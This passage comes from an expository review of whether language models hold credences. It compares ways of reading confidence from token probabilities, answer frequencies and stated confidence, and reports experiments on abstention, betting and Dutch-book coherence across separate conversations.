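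The best evidence that a model literally has credences would be an ability that credences explain better than anything else does. Keeling and Street consider a model that navigates a simulated space by text commands and then describes it. The model might have degrees of confidence about the layout, but it might also rely on statistical patterns in language. Somewhat better evidence comes from probes, small networks trained to predict from a model's activations whether a statement is true. Probes do better than chance, so the activations contain information about truth. But a probe could also succeed if the model had desires whose strength happened to correlate with truth, and a signal for true or false need not come in degrees. Keeling and Street therefore conclude that it is plausible but unproven that models have credences.

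### Turning "yes" into a credence

Even if a model trained for truthfulness has beliefs, its token probabilities are about words, whereas a credence is about a proposition. Hofweber and colleagues connect the two with a formula they call the Minimal Assent Connection, which starts from the probability that the model answers "yes" when asked whether a proposition is true. They arrive at it after rejecting two simpler formulas.

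As an example, take the question "Is it the case that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" and suppose that a model gives these probabilities to its possible replies:

| Reply | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.55 |
| Other agreement ("yeah", "indeed") | 0.07 |
| "No" | 0.17 |
| Other disagreement ("never") | 0.01 |
| "Probably" | 0.12 |
| A refusal to address the question | 0.08 |

The first formula takes the probability of "yes" as the credence, which gives 0.55. This is too low, because "yeah" and "indeed" also express agreement. One could instruct the model to answer only "yes" or "no", but that changes the prompt, and the definition would no longer apply to any model as it stands. The second formula therefore adds up all the ways of agreeing, including phrases of several tokens such as "I couldn't agree more". It calls the sum the assent probability, as(p), which is 0.62 here. This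 is also too low, because some of the remaining probability goes to replies that have nothing to do with whether the model believes the claim, such as the refusal. The final formula compares assent only with dissent, ds(p), the total probability of all the ways of disagreeing:

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)) = 0.62 / (0.62 + 0.18) = 0.775

As a practical shortcut, Hofweber and colleagues suggest using only the words "yes" and "no". In the example this gives 0.55/0.72, or about 0.76, though how closely it approximates the full calculation will vary from model to model.

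Keeling and Street examine the same three formulas, which they call the simple, additive and normalised bridge principles. A bridge principle is a rule for deriving credences from token probabilities. Keeling and Street reject the first two for much the same reasons, adding that a model gives some probability even to tokens such as "triangle" and "Basingstoke". They also reject the third. Its rationale is that "triangle" can be ignored because it expresses no attitude to the claim about Fincher, but the normalised principle also ignores "probably", "perhaps" and "unlikely", which do express an attitude.

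This matters little in the example, where "probably" has a probability of 0.12. But suppose that a model replies "probably" 90% of the time, "yes" 10% of the time and never "no". The formula gives it a credence of 0.10/0.10, or 1, even though it nearly always hedges. Counting "probably" as agreement still gives 1. One could let "probably" stand for a credence of 0.7 and take the average, which comes to 0.73. Keeling and Street object that repairs of this kind mix two scales, the probability of a word and the degree of confidence that the word expresses, with no obvious way to combine them into a single number.

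Hofweber and colleagues don't cite Keeling and Street, but the November 2025 revision of their paper discusses expressions of confidence, which they call epistemic markers. They deliberately leave these out when measuring credence. A model that writes "I am certain" ought to have a high credence, and one can check whether it does only if the credence doesn't depend on such phrases. They suggest reading "I am quite sure that p" as "p, and I am quite sure of it", where only the first half is assent. This explains why leaving out the hedges isn't arbitrary, but it doesn't deal with a model that nearly always replies "probably", because that reply contains no plain assertion to separate from the hedge.

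The revision doesn't answer a second objection, which is about how the question is worded. A model may give different probabilities after "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?", although these ask the same thing. Keeling and Street argue that any principle that uses one wording favours it arbitrarily. The Minimal Assent Connection always uses "Is it the case that p?", which makes the method uniform but doesn't explain why this wording reveals the credence and another does not.

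A defender of the definition could treat the difference between wordings as a fault in the model. Hofweber and colleagues do this for negation. Their definition doesn't require the probability of agreeing with "not p" to equal the probability of disagreeing with p, and they treat a mismatch as a failure of the model's rationality rather than a problem with the definition. But p and "not p" are two propositions, so a model can have two credences that fit together badly. Two wordings of one question concern a single proposition, so the definition has to determine which number is the credence before anybody can call the model incoherent. Averaging over many wordings would produce one number, but Keeling and Street reply that we would need a separate reason to think it reflects a credence.

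Hofweber and colleagues also acknowledge that their definition captures only "revealed belief", the belief that shows in a model's answers, and would fail for a model that had learned to lie. They understand lying as asserting something contrary to one's belief, so saying that a model lies assumes it has a belief that one could identify without relying on its answers.

### The accuracy argument for the probability axioms

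The formula doesn't guarantee that a model's credences obey the axioms of probability, since the credences in p and "not p" come from separate prompts. In the earlier example, a model gave rain 0.70 and dry weather 0.40, which exposes it to a Dutch book. Instead of a Dutch book argument, Hofweber and colleagues use an accuracy argument that the philosopher James Joyce published in 1998, which doesn't require the agent to bet or care about money.

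The argument starts from the idea that someone who aims at truth should have credences near 1 in true propositions and near 0 in false ones. The Brier score measures how far the credences fall short of this. It squares the distance between each credence and the truth value of its proposition, 1 for true and 0 for false, and adds up the squares:

Brier score = Σ (truth value − credence)²

A lower score is better. If it rains, credences of 0.70 in rain and 0.40 in dry weather have a score of 0.30² + 0.40² = 0.25. If it stays dry, their score is 0.70² + 0.60² = 0.85. Lowering both credences by 0.05, to 0.65 and 0.35, makes them add up to 1 and reduces the scores to 0.245 and 0.845, so the new credences are more accurate whatever the weather. Joyce showed that for every set of credences that breaks the axioms, there is another set that obeys them and is more accurate in all circumstances. No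 other pair is more accurate than 0.65 and 0.35 in both cases, since any change that improves the score for rain worsens the score for dry weather.

This argument supports the axioms only if the credences aim at accuracy, so Hofweber and colleagues apply it only to models trained for truthfulness. It is doubtful whether it applies even to them, because rewarding a model for true answers differs from rewarding it for accurate credences. As the biased coin showed, rewarding correct guesses pushes the token probability of the likelier answer towards 1. Suppose that this answer is right 70% of the time. If its token probability is the credence, the expected Brier score on a single proposition is 0.30 at a credence of 1 and only 0.21 at a credence of 0.70. Training for truthful answers can make the model's credences, as the Minimal Assent Connection defines them, less accurate. An opponent could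 agree that such a model aims at truth in what it writes and still deny that its token probabilities aim at accuracy.

Even if the norms do apply, contradictory answers are hard to interpret. Hofweber and colleagues point out that a chat model is subject to two requirements, because it learned from inconsistent text and was then rewarded for truthfulness. Its contradictions might be failures of rationality or faithful reproductions of the text. Telling these apart would require training a model on text whose consistency is known. Members of the same group have done this with partly synthetic text, and report that the model's probabilities appear to track how inconsistent the text was. Existing methods for changing a model's beliefs, however, fell far short of what Bayesian updating requires.

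Hofweber and colleagues don't think current models are rationally required to follow Bayesian updating. Updating is a response to evidence, which people get by observing the world or from one another, and the researchers find it unclear what would count as evidence for a language model. When developers edit a model's weights to correct a false belief, they change the model from outside, and the model isn't responding to reasons. But the beliefs that result from the edit should still be consistent with one another.

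### Answer frequency, temperature and stated confidence

Answer frequency avoids some of the trouble with "probably", because one can group hundreds of replies by meaning and count them. But Keeling and Street object that the person running the model chooses the temperature, which affects how often each answer appears. If a model has credences, they are presumably encoded in its weights, so changing the temperature doesn't change what the model believes.

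Keeling and Street reply that the temperature used in training, typically 1, is not arbitrary. Training corrected the probabilities at this temperature, and other temperatures distort them. The same reply works for the sampling method. Top-p sampling draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold p. With a threshold of 0.65, a model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.70 would always answer "yes", because "yes" alone passes the threshold. A threshold of 1 keeps every token at its original probability, so Keeling and Street treat that as the undistorted method.

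This removes two sources of distortion, but Keeling and Street still want a positive reason to think that answer frequencies reflect credences, and they don't find one. Such a reason is especially hard to find for models trained on rewards, which may give their best guess in nearly every sample, even at temperature 1, however unsure they are.

Stated confidence looks more direct because the model gives a number, but Keeling and Street object that this number is itself a sample. Even if the model has a credence, whether a single reply reports it is partly a matter of chance. They are more sympathetic to asking the same question a hundred times. If 95% is the most common reply and nearly all the others lie between 93% and 97%, one might infer a credence of about 95%, much as a person with a given degree of confidence would give roughly the same figure each time.

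A narrow range of replies could have another cause. Qwen3-32B gave many ratings of exactly 95% in the sentiment test, perhaps only because it tends to write that number. Keeling and Street have a similar worry about all reports of confidence. People who say they are fairly sure usually are, but a model has learned, by means quite unlike those behind human speech, to reproduce how people talk about their confidence, and could do so without having any.

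How certain a model appears also depends on the format of the question. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) compares three ways for a model to show uncertainty: in words, by abstaining, or by choosing a number on a scale where 5 means certain. When the model should have been uncertain, it expressed certainty 14% of the time in words, 27% of the time when it could abstain and 80% of the time on the numerical scale, where it tended to give a 5 whatever the case. A credence shouldn't depend on how someone asks about it, so at most one of the three formats can have elicited it accurately.

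### Credence as a propensity to sample

An older proposal about human minds may supply the positive reason that Keeling and Street miss. In *Subjective Probability as Sampling Propensity* (2016), Icard defends the hypothesis that the brain represents probabilities with generative models, internal processes that can produce possible situations. Someone's credence in an event is then roughly how often their intuitive model would produce it. For example, when people hear that a room contains a sink, they think it more likely that the room contains a stove. On this hypothesis, that is because their model of rooms produces a stove more often when given a sink. The brain doesn't have to store a number for every proposition, which would take an implausible amount of memory.

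The analogous view for a language model is that its credence is its output distribution at temperature 1. This view needs no bridge principle, because a 70% tendency to answer "yes" is itself a credence of 0.70. Answer frequency would be the right measure for the same reason that spinning a roulette wheel many times is the right way to find its odds.

The analogy is imperfect in two ways. First, Icard's proposal concerns a tendency to sample states of the world, while a language model samples text. A tendency to write "heads" need not match any view about the coin, as in the biased coin example. Second, Icard restricts the proposal to intuitive judgments, such as guessing how long a 75-year-old will live. It doesn't cover a doctor who looks up statistics, orders tests and calculates the probability of an infection. A model that writes pages of reasoning before it answers seems closer to the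 doctor, and its answer frequencies also depend on which line of reasoning it samples.

Icard also says that any notion of subjective probability should capture how likely things look from the agent's point of view, respond to evidence, and combine with the agent's desires to guide action. The last condition goes back to Frank Ramsey, who described a degree of belief as "the extent to which we are prepared to act on it". This condition suggests a test that doesn't depend on any theory of how models represent probability. We can measure a model's confidence and see whether it predicts, or better still causes, what the model does when confidence ought to matter.

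### Whether confidence guides what a model does

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* applies this test to abstaining. GPT-4o first answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each, and the researchers recorded the token probability of the option it chose. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. They warned the model that some questions might have no correct answer, though every question had one. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, and its accuracy on those it answered was 69.1%, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer everything.

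The researchers rescaled the token probabilities at a temperature of 4.1, chosen using a separate set of questions so that confidence would match accuracy. Rescaled confidence in the first round predicted whether GPT-4o would abstain in the second. The model was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%, and each rise of 10 percentage points in confidence lowered the probability of abstaining by about 12 points. The effect of confidence was roughly ten times that of the question's difficulty, its subject matter or how easy the answer was to look up.

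Token probabilities rescaled at the fitted temperature of 4.1 fitted GPT-4o's decisions to abstain better than the unscaled probabilities did, with an R² (a measure of fit from 0 to 1) of 0.153 against 0.063. If a credence is whatever guides action, this favours the probabilities at 4.1 over those at temperature 1, the training temperature, which Keeling and Street defend. But the better fit may be partly a statistical effect. Rescaling spreads out values that would otherwise crowd together near 1, which can improve a regression's fit without bringing the numbers any closer to a credence.

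In another experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to answer only if it was more than a certain percentage confident, and varied the percentage from 0 to 100. The threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain was approximately

threshold = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

where both are percentages. At a confidence of 80% this gives about 46%. An agent with a credence of 0.80 that followed the instruction would always answer at a threshold of 46%, but GPT-4o abstained half the time. The slope, which should be 1 for an agent that compares its confidence directly with the threshold, was 0.66 for Gemma 3 27B, 1.05 for a DeepSeek model and 1.80 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's decisions therefore depend on something that rises and falls with its token confidence, but they don't treat that confidence as a probability of being right.

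To test whether confidence affects abstention, the researchers changed Gemma's activations as it worked on 500 new questions. They subtracted its average activations on low-confidence questions from those on high-confidence questions, then added the resulting pattern or its reverse. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of the questions with no change, 66.5% with the strongest low-confidence pattern, and 7.0% with the strongest high-confidence pattern. Using statistical analysis, the researchers attributed 67% of the effect to changes in the model's confidence and 26% to changes in how it used that confidence to decide.

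This is the most direct evidence that something like confidence controls what a model does, but the way the researchers built the pattern weakens that evidence. They defined high confidence as a large gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining, and later measured abstaining in the same setting. A pattern chosen because it goes with a low probability of abstaining might well reduce abstaining even if it doesn't represent how sure the model is of its answer.

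Stated confidence passes the test too. In a separate conversation, each of four models saw the question and its own earlier answer, and rated how likely the answer was to be correct. This rating predicted abstaining in all four models even after the researchers controlled for token confidence, and token confidence also improved on predictions made from the rating alone. The two measures correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4. The test is meant to identify the number that guides behaviour, but two different numbers pass it, each with some influence of its own.

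Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested behaviour that is closer to betting in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* They offered models a series of nine contracts to write short computer programs. For each contract, the model gave its probability of success and then accepted or declined. Accepting earned it $1 if the program worked and lost it $1 if the program failed, so each contract was in effect an even-money bet on the model's own success. A model that cared only about average profit should accept whenever its credence in success is above 0.50, because the expected profit is 2 × credence − 1 dollars. The model could solve half the tasks, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average.

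All the models, from the Llama, GPT and Claude families, overestimated their chances. Given those estimates, however, Barkan and colleagues found their decisions approximately rational. For each level of profit so far, they looked for the threshold that best separated the accepted contracts from the declined ones, and nearly all decisions fell on the right side of it. They also worked out how much each model seemed to value money. At its threshold the model should be indifferent between taking and refusing the contract. If a model with no profit so far accepts only when its stated confidence is above 70%, then

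0.70 × value of +$1 + 0.30 × value of −$1 = 0

and losing a dollar must count about 2.3 times as much as gaining one. All the models were averse to risk in this way. Barkan and colleagues take the results as support for the idea that models report their confidence reliably.

Two problems weaken this evidence. The models gave the probability and then the decision in one reply, so the two may agree only because a model that has just written "90%" tends to write "yes" next. A link between the rating and the decision is harder to explain this way in the abstention experiments, where they came from separate conversations. The threshold was also the one that best fitted the decisions, so a model that accepted nearly every contract would appear to follow a threshold closely whatever confidence it stated.

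The clearest sign of a gap between stated confidence and behaviour is what some models did after failing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted far fewer contracts as it gained experience. By the fifth contract it accepted about half, the share a perfect predictor would accept, but its stated confidence fell much less. Barkan and colleagues explain this by strong risk aversion. But the model may also have become less confident than the numbers it wrote, or it may simply have followed the prompt, which told it to be more careful after accepting a contract and failing. The threshold method can't distinguish these explanations, because it allows the threshold to change with the model's profit. In each case, the model changed its decisions after reading the outcomes of earlier contracts, which looks like a response to evidence of the kind that Hofweber and colleagues doubt current models can have.

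The two criteria for a credence, that it should aim at truth and that it should guide action, may favour different measures. In the experiments described earlier, Kumaran found that stated confidence predicted whether a model would stand by its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right. A further analysis of four models that didn't reason before answering compared how much each measure contributed on its own. Token probability accounted for 42% to 87% of the explained variance in correctness, and stated confidence typically for about 2%. For abstention, the typical figures were 34% for the better of the two kinds of stated confidence and 11% for token probability. Someone who agrees with Hofweber and colleagues that belief aims at truth has reason to choose token probability, at least in models of this kind, while someone who follows Ramsey has reason to choose stated confidence.

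A third possibility is that the model's degree of belief is an internal state behind both measures. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* reports that the activations of Gemma 3 27B just before it answered explained 39% of the variance in its stated confidence and 58% in its token confidence. Given the activations, neither measure helped to predict the other. The paper suggests that both measures partly reflect one richer internal representation of confidence. This would explain why the two are related but far from identical, and why each has its own connection with behaviour.

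So far, researchers can find this state only by training probes to predict the two measures, so they have no independent way of determining what number, if any, it assigns to a proposition. The state also separated right answers from wrong ones only modestly, with an AUROC of 0.59. If it has several dimensions, as the researchers propose, it may contain no single number to which the axioms of probability could apply.

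## Whether coherence is required across separate conversations

Suppose a language model has a credence of 0.70 that it will rain. This violates a coherence norm only if the same thinker also has a conflicting credence, such as 0.40 that it will not rain. Anyone testing a model for coherence therefore needs at least two answers and must decide whether to collect them in one conversation or in separate ones.

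The two answers being checked for coherence can come from one response, as when a model writes "Rain is 70% likely, and there is a 40% chance that it stays dry." They can also come from different turns of one conversation, if a user asks about rain, reads "70%" and then asks about dry weather. Or a researcher can ask each question in a fresh conversation. Within a response or a conversation, the model computes the later number from text that includes the earlier one. Separate conversations share only the model's weights and any standing instructions, so what the model writes in one can't affect another unless the product stores notes between them.

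Most coherence tests ask their questions in separate conversations. This is hard to avoid when measuring token probabilities, because if both questions were in one text, the second probability would depend on the answer to the first. Measuring even one answer frequency takes many conversations. Only stated confidence is easy to collect twice in one response. Whether most of the published evidence of incoherence is evidence of irrationality therefore depends on whether the norms of coherence apply across conversations.

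### Why separate answers might have to agree

*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* gives an explicit argument that coherence is required across separate conversations. It represents a model's beliefs as a probability measure over a space of possible worlds, and every question has a correct answer in each world. A model that is unsure who directed *Fight Club* is unsure which world it is in, and its credence in "Fincher" is the total probability of the worlds where Fincher directed the film. "Did Fincher direct it?" and "Did somebody else direct it?" are questions about the same worlds, so the model's credences in "yes" must add up to 1 even if they come from separate conversations.

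The Dutch book leads to the same conclusion, because a bookmaker can sell the model the rain ticket in one conversation and the dry-weather ticket in another, and whoever covers the model's bets still loses $0.10.

The researchers ask whether a single such measure of belief could explain the numbers a model gives, without assuming that any model has one. If none could, either the model's beliefs are incoherent or the method of reading them is faulty, and the researchers think nobody should rely on the numbers as probabilities in either case.

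But the betting argument reveals a fault in a thinker only if the same thinker accepts both prices. The philosopher David Christensen pointed out in 1991 that a bookmaker can also make a Dutch book against a married couple. If one spouse has a credence of 0.70 in rain and the other has a credence of 0.40 in dry weather, selling each of them a ticket guarantees that the household loses $0.10, yet neither spouse need be irrational.

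A company whose chatbot quotes prices would want it to give every customer the same price, just as it would want two employees to quote the same price. That is a good reason to build a consistent product, whether or not the answers come from a single believer. But calling the model irrational for giving two conflicting answers requires showing that the same believer holds both.

### Who holds the two answers

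The weights are an obvious candidate for what holds a model's beliefs, because both conversations use them. Keeling and Street presumably mean the weights when they say that changing the temperature doesn't change what a model believes. But the weights produce no answer without input text, and the answer depends on that text in ways that have little to do with the question.

In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) proves that perfect pretraining can make a model's probability for a claim depend on the context. For example, the training text might have two equally productive writers, one who always asserts a claim and one who always denies it. The first writes formally 70% of the time and the second 30%. A model that predicts this text perfectly gives the claim a probability of 0.70 after a formal prompt and 0.30 after an informal one. A bookmaker can then buy a ticket that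 pays $1 if the claim is true for $0.30 in an informal conversation, sell it for $0.70 in a formal one, and keep $0.40 whether or not the claim is true. More data or a larger model would not help, because pretraining never compares the model's answers to one question in two contexts.

One can object that the model has done nothing irrational, since style is evidence about who is writing. Dragonevskiy agrees, but replies that someone who asks a chatbot a question chooses the style or language freely, and that this choice isn't evidence of whether the claim is true. He describes the result as a mismatch between imitating text, which pretraining rewards, and answering questions, which users want. The example therefore gives little support to the view that the weights hold contradictory beliefs, because 0.70 and 0.30 are both correct predictions about writers and the model has no single probability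 for the claim itself. Further training might give it one, but the theorem doesn't cover further training.

If the believer is the conversation instead, each new chat is a new believer. This view fits some of the facts better, because a conversation can take in evidence and correct an earlier answer, while the weights stay the same whatever a user tells the model. On this view, two conversations that disagree are like Christensen's married couple, who can hold different beliefs without either spouse being irrational.

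Brian Hedden's *Time-Slice Rationality* (2015) seems to support the view that coherence is not required across separate conversations. Hedden argues that norms of rationality apply only to attitudes that someone has at the same time. On this view, a person's past beliefs bear on what they should believe now only as another person's opinions would. If a person's opinions on Monday and Tuesday need not cohere, it is hard to see why a language model's opinions in two separate conversations should.

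The comparison with two people doesn't fit most tests, however, because both conversations start from the same weights and instructions and differ only in the question. Spouses can reasonably disagree because they have seen different things, but the two conversations have no such difference in evidence. Their answers show how a single state would respond to each question. Nobody can observe this in a person, because hearing the first question changes the person before they hear the second. If these dispositions amount to credences, the state has both at once, and Hedden's restriction doesn't excuse any incoherence between them. A defender of the conversation view has to reply that the state has no opinion about rain until somebody asks, and forms one in response to the wording.

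A compromise drawn from the literature on fragmented minds is to treat the weights as one believer with inconsistent parts. In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), David Lewis recalls once believing that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He didn't notice the contradiction because different parts of his beliefs guided him on different occasions. When the parts came together, he changed his mind. Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo develop the idea in *Fragmentation and Information Access* (2021) by listing what information a person can use for each purpose. Someone may be unable to think of an English word that ends in "mt" but agree at once that "dreamt" is one.

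Language models fit the description of a fragmented mind well, since different prompts give access to different information. But fragmentation explains an inconsistency without removing it, and Lewis revised his beliefs once he noticed the conflict. A model can do something similar within a conversation, but its weights don't change, so the next conversation may repeat the mistake. The account also becomes empty if every prompt gets its own fragment, because then no pattern of answers could be incoherent. It needs an independent reason for drawing the boundaries, such as evidence that a model knows something in English but not in Russian.

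A chatbot's developers also train it to present the same character, such as ChatGPT or Claude, in every conversation, and that character could be the believer. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) similarly proposes fixing one role for each set of questions, such as a weather forecaster, and testing for coherence only within that role. Under this test, a model can play an optimist in one conversation and a pessimist in another. But rewording a question doesn't change the role, so Andrews counts it against the model when different wordings get different answers.

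A character can be inconsistent merely because its author was careless. Dr Watson's war wound is in his shoulder in one Sherlock Holmes story and in his leg in another, but readers don't conclude that he had contradictory beliefs about it. If ChatGPT is also a character, its conflicting answers may show only that its training failed to make it consistent.

Andrews avoids part of this problem because his tests don't require a believer. They check whether a model's answers could have come from some coherent set of probabilities. If so, no further test of the same answers can show them to be incoherent. The tests are therefore informative about the answers whichever view of the believer is right.

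### Measuring the largest guaranteed loss

Probabilities that sum to 1.10 instead of 1 are easy to spot, but a dozen related questions allow too many combinations of bets to check by hand. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) describes a four-step method that uses a computer to find the best combination.

1. List the events that the model gave probabilities for, and the possible outcomes that these events distinguish. For the weather example, the outcomes are rain and no rain.
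2. Let a bettor place any stake b on each event at the model's probability p. A ticket costs b × p and pays b if the event happens. A negative stake is a bet against the event.
3. For each outcome, add up the bettor's profit on all the bets, and note the lowest total.
4. Find the stakes that make this lowest total as high as possible, while the sizes of the stakes add up to no more than 1.

In symbols, where Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 otherwise:

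guaranteed profit = max over b of minⱼ Σᵢ bᵢ (Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ), with Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

Finding the stakes with the largest guaranteed profit is a linear programme, which standard software solves exactly. With credences of 0.70 in rain and 0.40 in no rain, the best stakes are −0.5 on each event. The bettor makes −0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.05 if it rains and 0.5 × 0.70 − 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.05 if it stays dry. This profit is also the smallest limit on how far each probability may move that still allows them all to be made coherent. Here, moving each by 0.05 gives 0.65 and 0.35. If the largest guaranteed profit is zero, the probabilities are already coherent.

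Andrews and Sarkar applied the method to share prices. They showed a model the last 60 daily returns of an unnamed stock and divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges. These ranges combine into 14 events, such as "the return is in the lowest range" or "the return is not in the lowest range". They asked the model for each event's probability in a separate session, because questions from different users also reach a model in separate sessions.

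In one case, the open model GPT-OSS-120B gave a probability of 0.4000 to one range for a stock, 0.3833 to the next, and 0.8167 to the two combined, although the parts add up to only 0.7833. Someone betting at these probabilities who stakes a third on each part and a third against the whole gains (0.8167 − 0.7833)/3, or about 0.011, whatever the stock does.

That was an unusually bad case. Across 100 combinations of stock and date, with five runs each, the guaranteed profit for GPT-OSS-120B averaged $0.0021 per dollar staked, and it exceeded 1% in only six. Andrews and Sarkar then tested 14 other models with one run each. The least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2, averaged $0.199 per dollar. The more coherent models also tended to forecast better, with a rank correlation of 0.91, but the models differed far less in accuracy than in coherence, with average squared errors between 0.197 and 0.216.

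Chance explains little of the incoherence in GPT-OSS-120B, since 95% of its answers were identical in all five runs. Averaging the runs before the test (see the next section) made only a modest difference. Irrelevant remarks mattered much more. When the prompt included a note from the user such as "my gut says the probability is around 70%", the guaranteed profit rose by up to ten times. Such a remark may well pull the model's probabilities for an event and its opposite both towards 70%, so that they add up to more than 100%.

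Questions that link several events also increased incoherence. Andrews and Sarkar compared sets of eight events about two stocks. Some sets contained all the parts of an event, so the parts had to add up to the whole, and others contained parts of different events. The guaranteed profit was about 0.001 higher for the complete sets, although both had the same number of questions.

One cannot easily dismiss these tests by arguing that no single believer gave all the answers. The model received the same role, instructions and 60 returns each time, and only the event in question changed. The objection would require that asking about an event and asking about its opposite create different believers.

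### How the verdict depends on the measure

In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested two measures of the same model on the same questions. They also tested Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that answers with a probability instead of text. The 160 items came from two sources. The model had to decide whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither in one, and whether a medical study supports a "yes", a "no" or neither in the other. Because exactly one of three labels was correct, the researchers could ask about each label whether it applied, whether it didn't apply and whether one of the other two applied. Finally, they asked which label was correct.

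They sent each question in a separate request, twice to Jev and once per measure to the open model Qwen3.8-27B, apart from a repeat of 20 items to check the token probabilities for noise. For token probability, they in effect used Hofweber and colleagues' shortcut, which considers only "yes" and "no". For stated confidence, Qwen3.8-27B wrote out the probabilities. The probabilities of "the label is X" and "the label is not X" should add up to 1. Over 480 such pairs, Li and colleagues found:

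| | Average distance of the sum from 1 | "Yes" to both | "No" to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 31 pairs | 1 pair |
| Qwen3.8-27B, token probability | 0.293 | 4 pairs | 196 pairs |
| Qwen3.8-27B, stated confidence | 0.122 | 47 pairs | 10 pairs |

Qwen3.8-27B tends to reject both a claim and its negation when judged by token probability, but is more likely to accept both when judged by stated confidence. On the items about whether one sentence follows from another, its token probabilities averaged 0.11 for "the label is entailment" and 0.42 for "the label is not entailment". By Hofweber and colleagues' definition, these probabilities are the model's credences, and they are badly incoherent. If stated confidence is treated as the credence instead, the incoherence is smaller and in the opposite direction.

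Jev came closest to coherence on these pairs, but with three labels, its probabilities for the separate claims added up to 1.14 on average, and to more than 1 for 159 of the 160 items. When Jev was asked to choose among the labels, its probabilities always added up to 1, because it reports them as a distribution. Repeating identical requests changed its answers by only about 0.01 on average, too little to explain the gaps. Some of the incoherence may come from wording, though. Jev's probabilities for "not X" and "one of the other two", which mean the same thing here, differed by 0.060 on average, about as much as its error on negation.

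Answer frequency passes one of these tests automatically, because the shares of the different answers to one question always add up to 1. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* uses 16 samples from the reasoning model Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking for each of 1,500 factual questions. When the model instead stated its confidence in each of its answers, the total for a question differed from 1 by 5.06 on average, because the model was almost certain of several rival answers to the same question.

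Answer frequency did badly on questions with two steps, such as "Where was the director of *Fight Club* born?" Anyone who answers this correctly has also answered "Where was David Fincher born?", so confidence in the first answer should not be higher than in the second. With 16 samples per question, confidence in the two-step answer was higher in 31% of cases. Some of these violations may be due to chance, since a share of 75% among 16 samples has a standard error of about 11 percentage points.

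The researchers also compared the confidence in the full question with the product of the confidences in its two steps, which should be equal. The average gap was 0.257 when confidence was measured by answer frequency and only 0.060 when the model stated its confidence. The smaller gap is weak evidence of coherence, because stated confidence was nearly always close to 1, which makes the product close to 1 too, and a model that is certain of everything can pass many tests of coherence.

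Dragonevskiy ran into the same problem with token probabilities. He tested four small models (1.5 to 7 billion parameters) on groups of related claims and computed the guaranteed profit for each group. When all the questions in a group had the same format, the median profit was below 0.025 for every model. He had decided in advance that the project would be worthwhile only if the median was at least 0.05. The 7-billion-parameter model had a median of almost zero, but its probabilities were nearly all close to 0 or 1.

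The same claims produced larger profits when Dragonevskiy compared a Russian yes-or-no question with an English true-or-false question. Profits on these pairs averaged between 0.02 and 0.15 per dollar staked, depending on the model. The 7-billion-parameter model was consistent about capital cities but not about which of two mountains is higher. He made this comparison only after seeing the main result, so it is weaker evidence than a test planned in advance, but it matches what his theorem predicts.

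### Asking the questions together

Most of these tests can't distinguish a model that is unable to reason about probability from one that lacks access to its other answers. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested models with and without that access. They wrote variants of forecasting questions about politics, business and technology, each with a known logical relation to the original. Three models then stated probabilities at temperature 0.7, either with each question in its own chat or with all related questions in one chat. The description of the procedure doesn't include the number of samples behind each probability.

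In separate chats, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 50% chance that a Democrat would win the 2028 US presidential election and a 55% chance that somebody else would. It also gave a higher probability that Russia would control at least 75% of the Donbass by a certain date than that it would control at least 70%. The violation rate was above 50% for almost every combination of model and norm. In a single chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario out of 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

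Filbry and colleagues counted even tiny deviations as violations, so ordinary sampling noise could account for many of the violations in separate chats. Some of their paired questions also differ in meaning. Courts can block a postal voting rule temporarily without striking it down, so giving these two events different probabilities need not be a mistake.

They conclude that models can apply the basic rules of probability but don't have a lasting set of beliefs that all conversations share. That fits Lewis's account, in which beliefs become consistent once they are brought together. But the improvement within one chat may involve little more than subtraction. In separate chats, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026 and an 88% chance that it would not. Asked both questions in one chat, a model that answered 35% to the first could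 answer 65% to the second. If the questions came in the opposite order, it could answer 88% and then 12%. Each chat would be coherent, but one would put the chance of a blockade or quarantine at 35% and the other at 12%. Someone who thinks each conversation is a separate believer can accept this, but it doesn't help a user who wants to know how likely a blockade is.

Andrews and Sarkar found a similar effect in GPT-OSS-120B. The guaranteed profit fell almost to zero when one prompt asked for all 14 probabilities, and it also fell when an event and its complement appeared together. Pairing largely unrelated events made the answers less coherent. The improvement therefore comes from seeing logically related questions together, not just from answering several at once.

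Jev didn't benefit when Li and colleagues sent it all ten questions about an item in one request, in random order and without labels that would reveal how they were related. Its average error on negation was 0.064, the same as with separate requests. The company hasn't published how Jev works, so it is unclear whether Jev considers the other questions when answering each one.

Training that rewards consistency can also make a model's answers more consistent across conversations that share no text. Dragonevskiy trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a penalty equal to the profit a bettor could make from its answers. Half of the runs in the first experiment failed. Some models gave every claim a probability of about 0.5, which is coherent but useless, and others gave extreme probabilities that did not match the facts.

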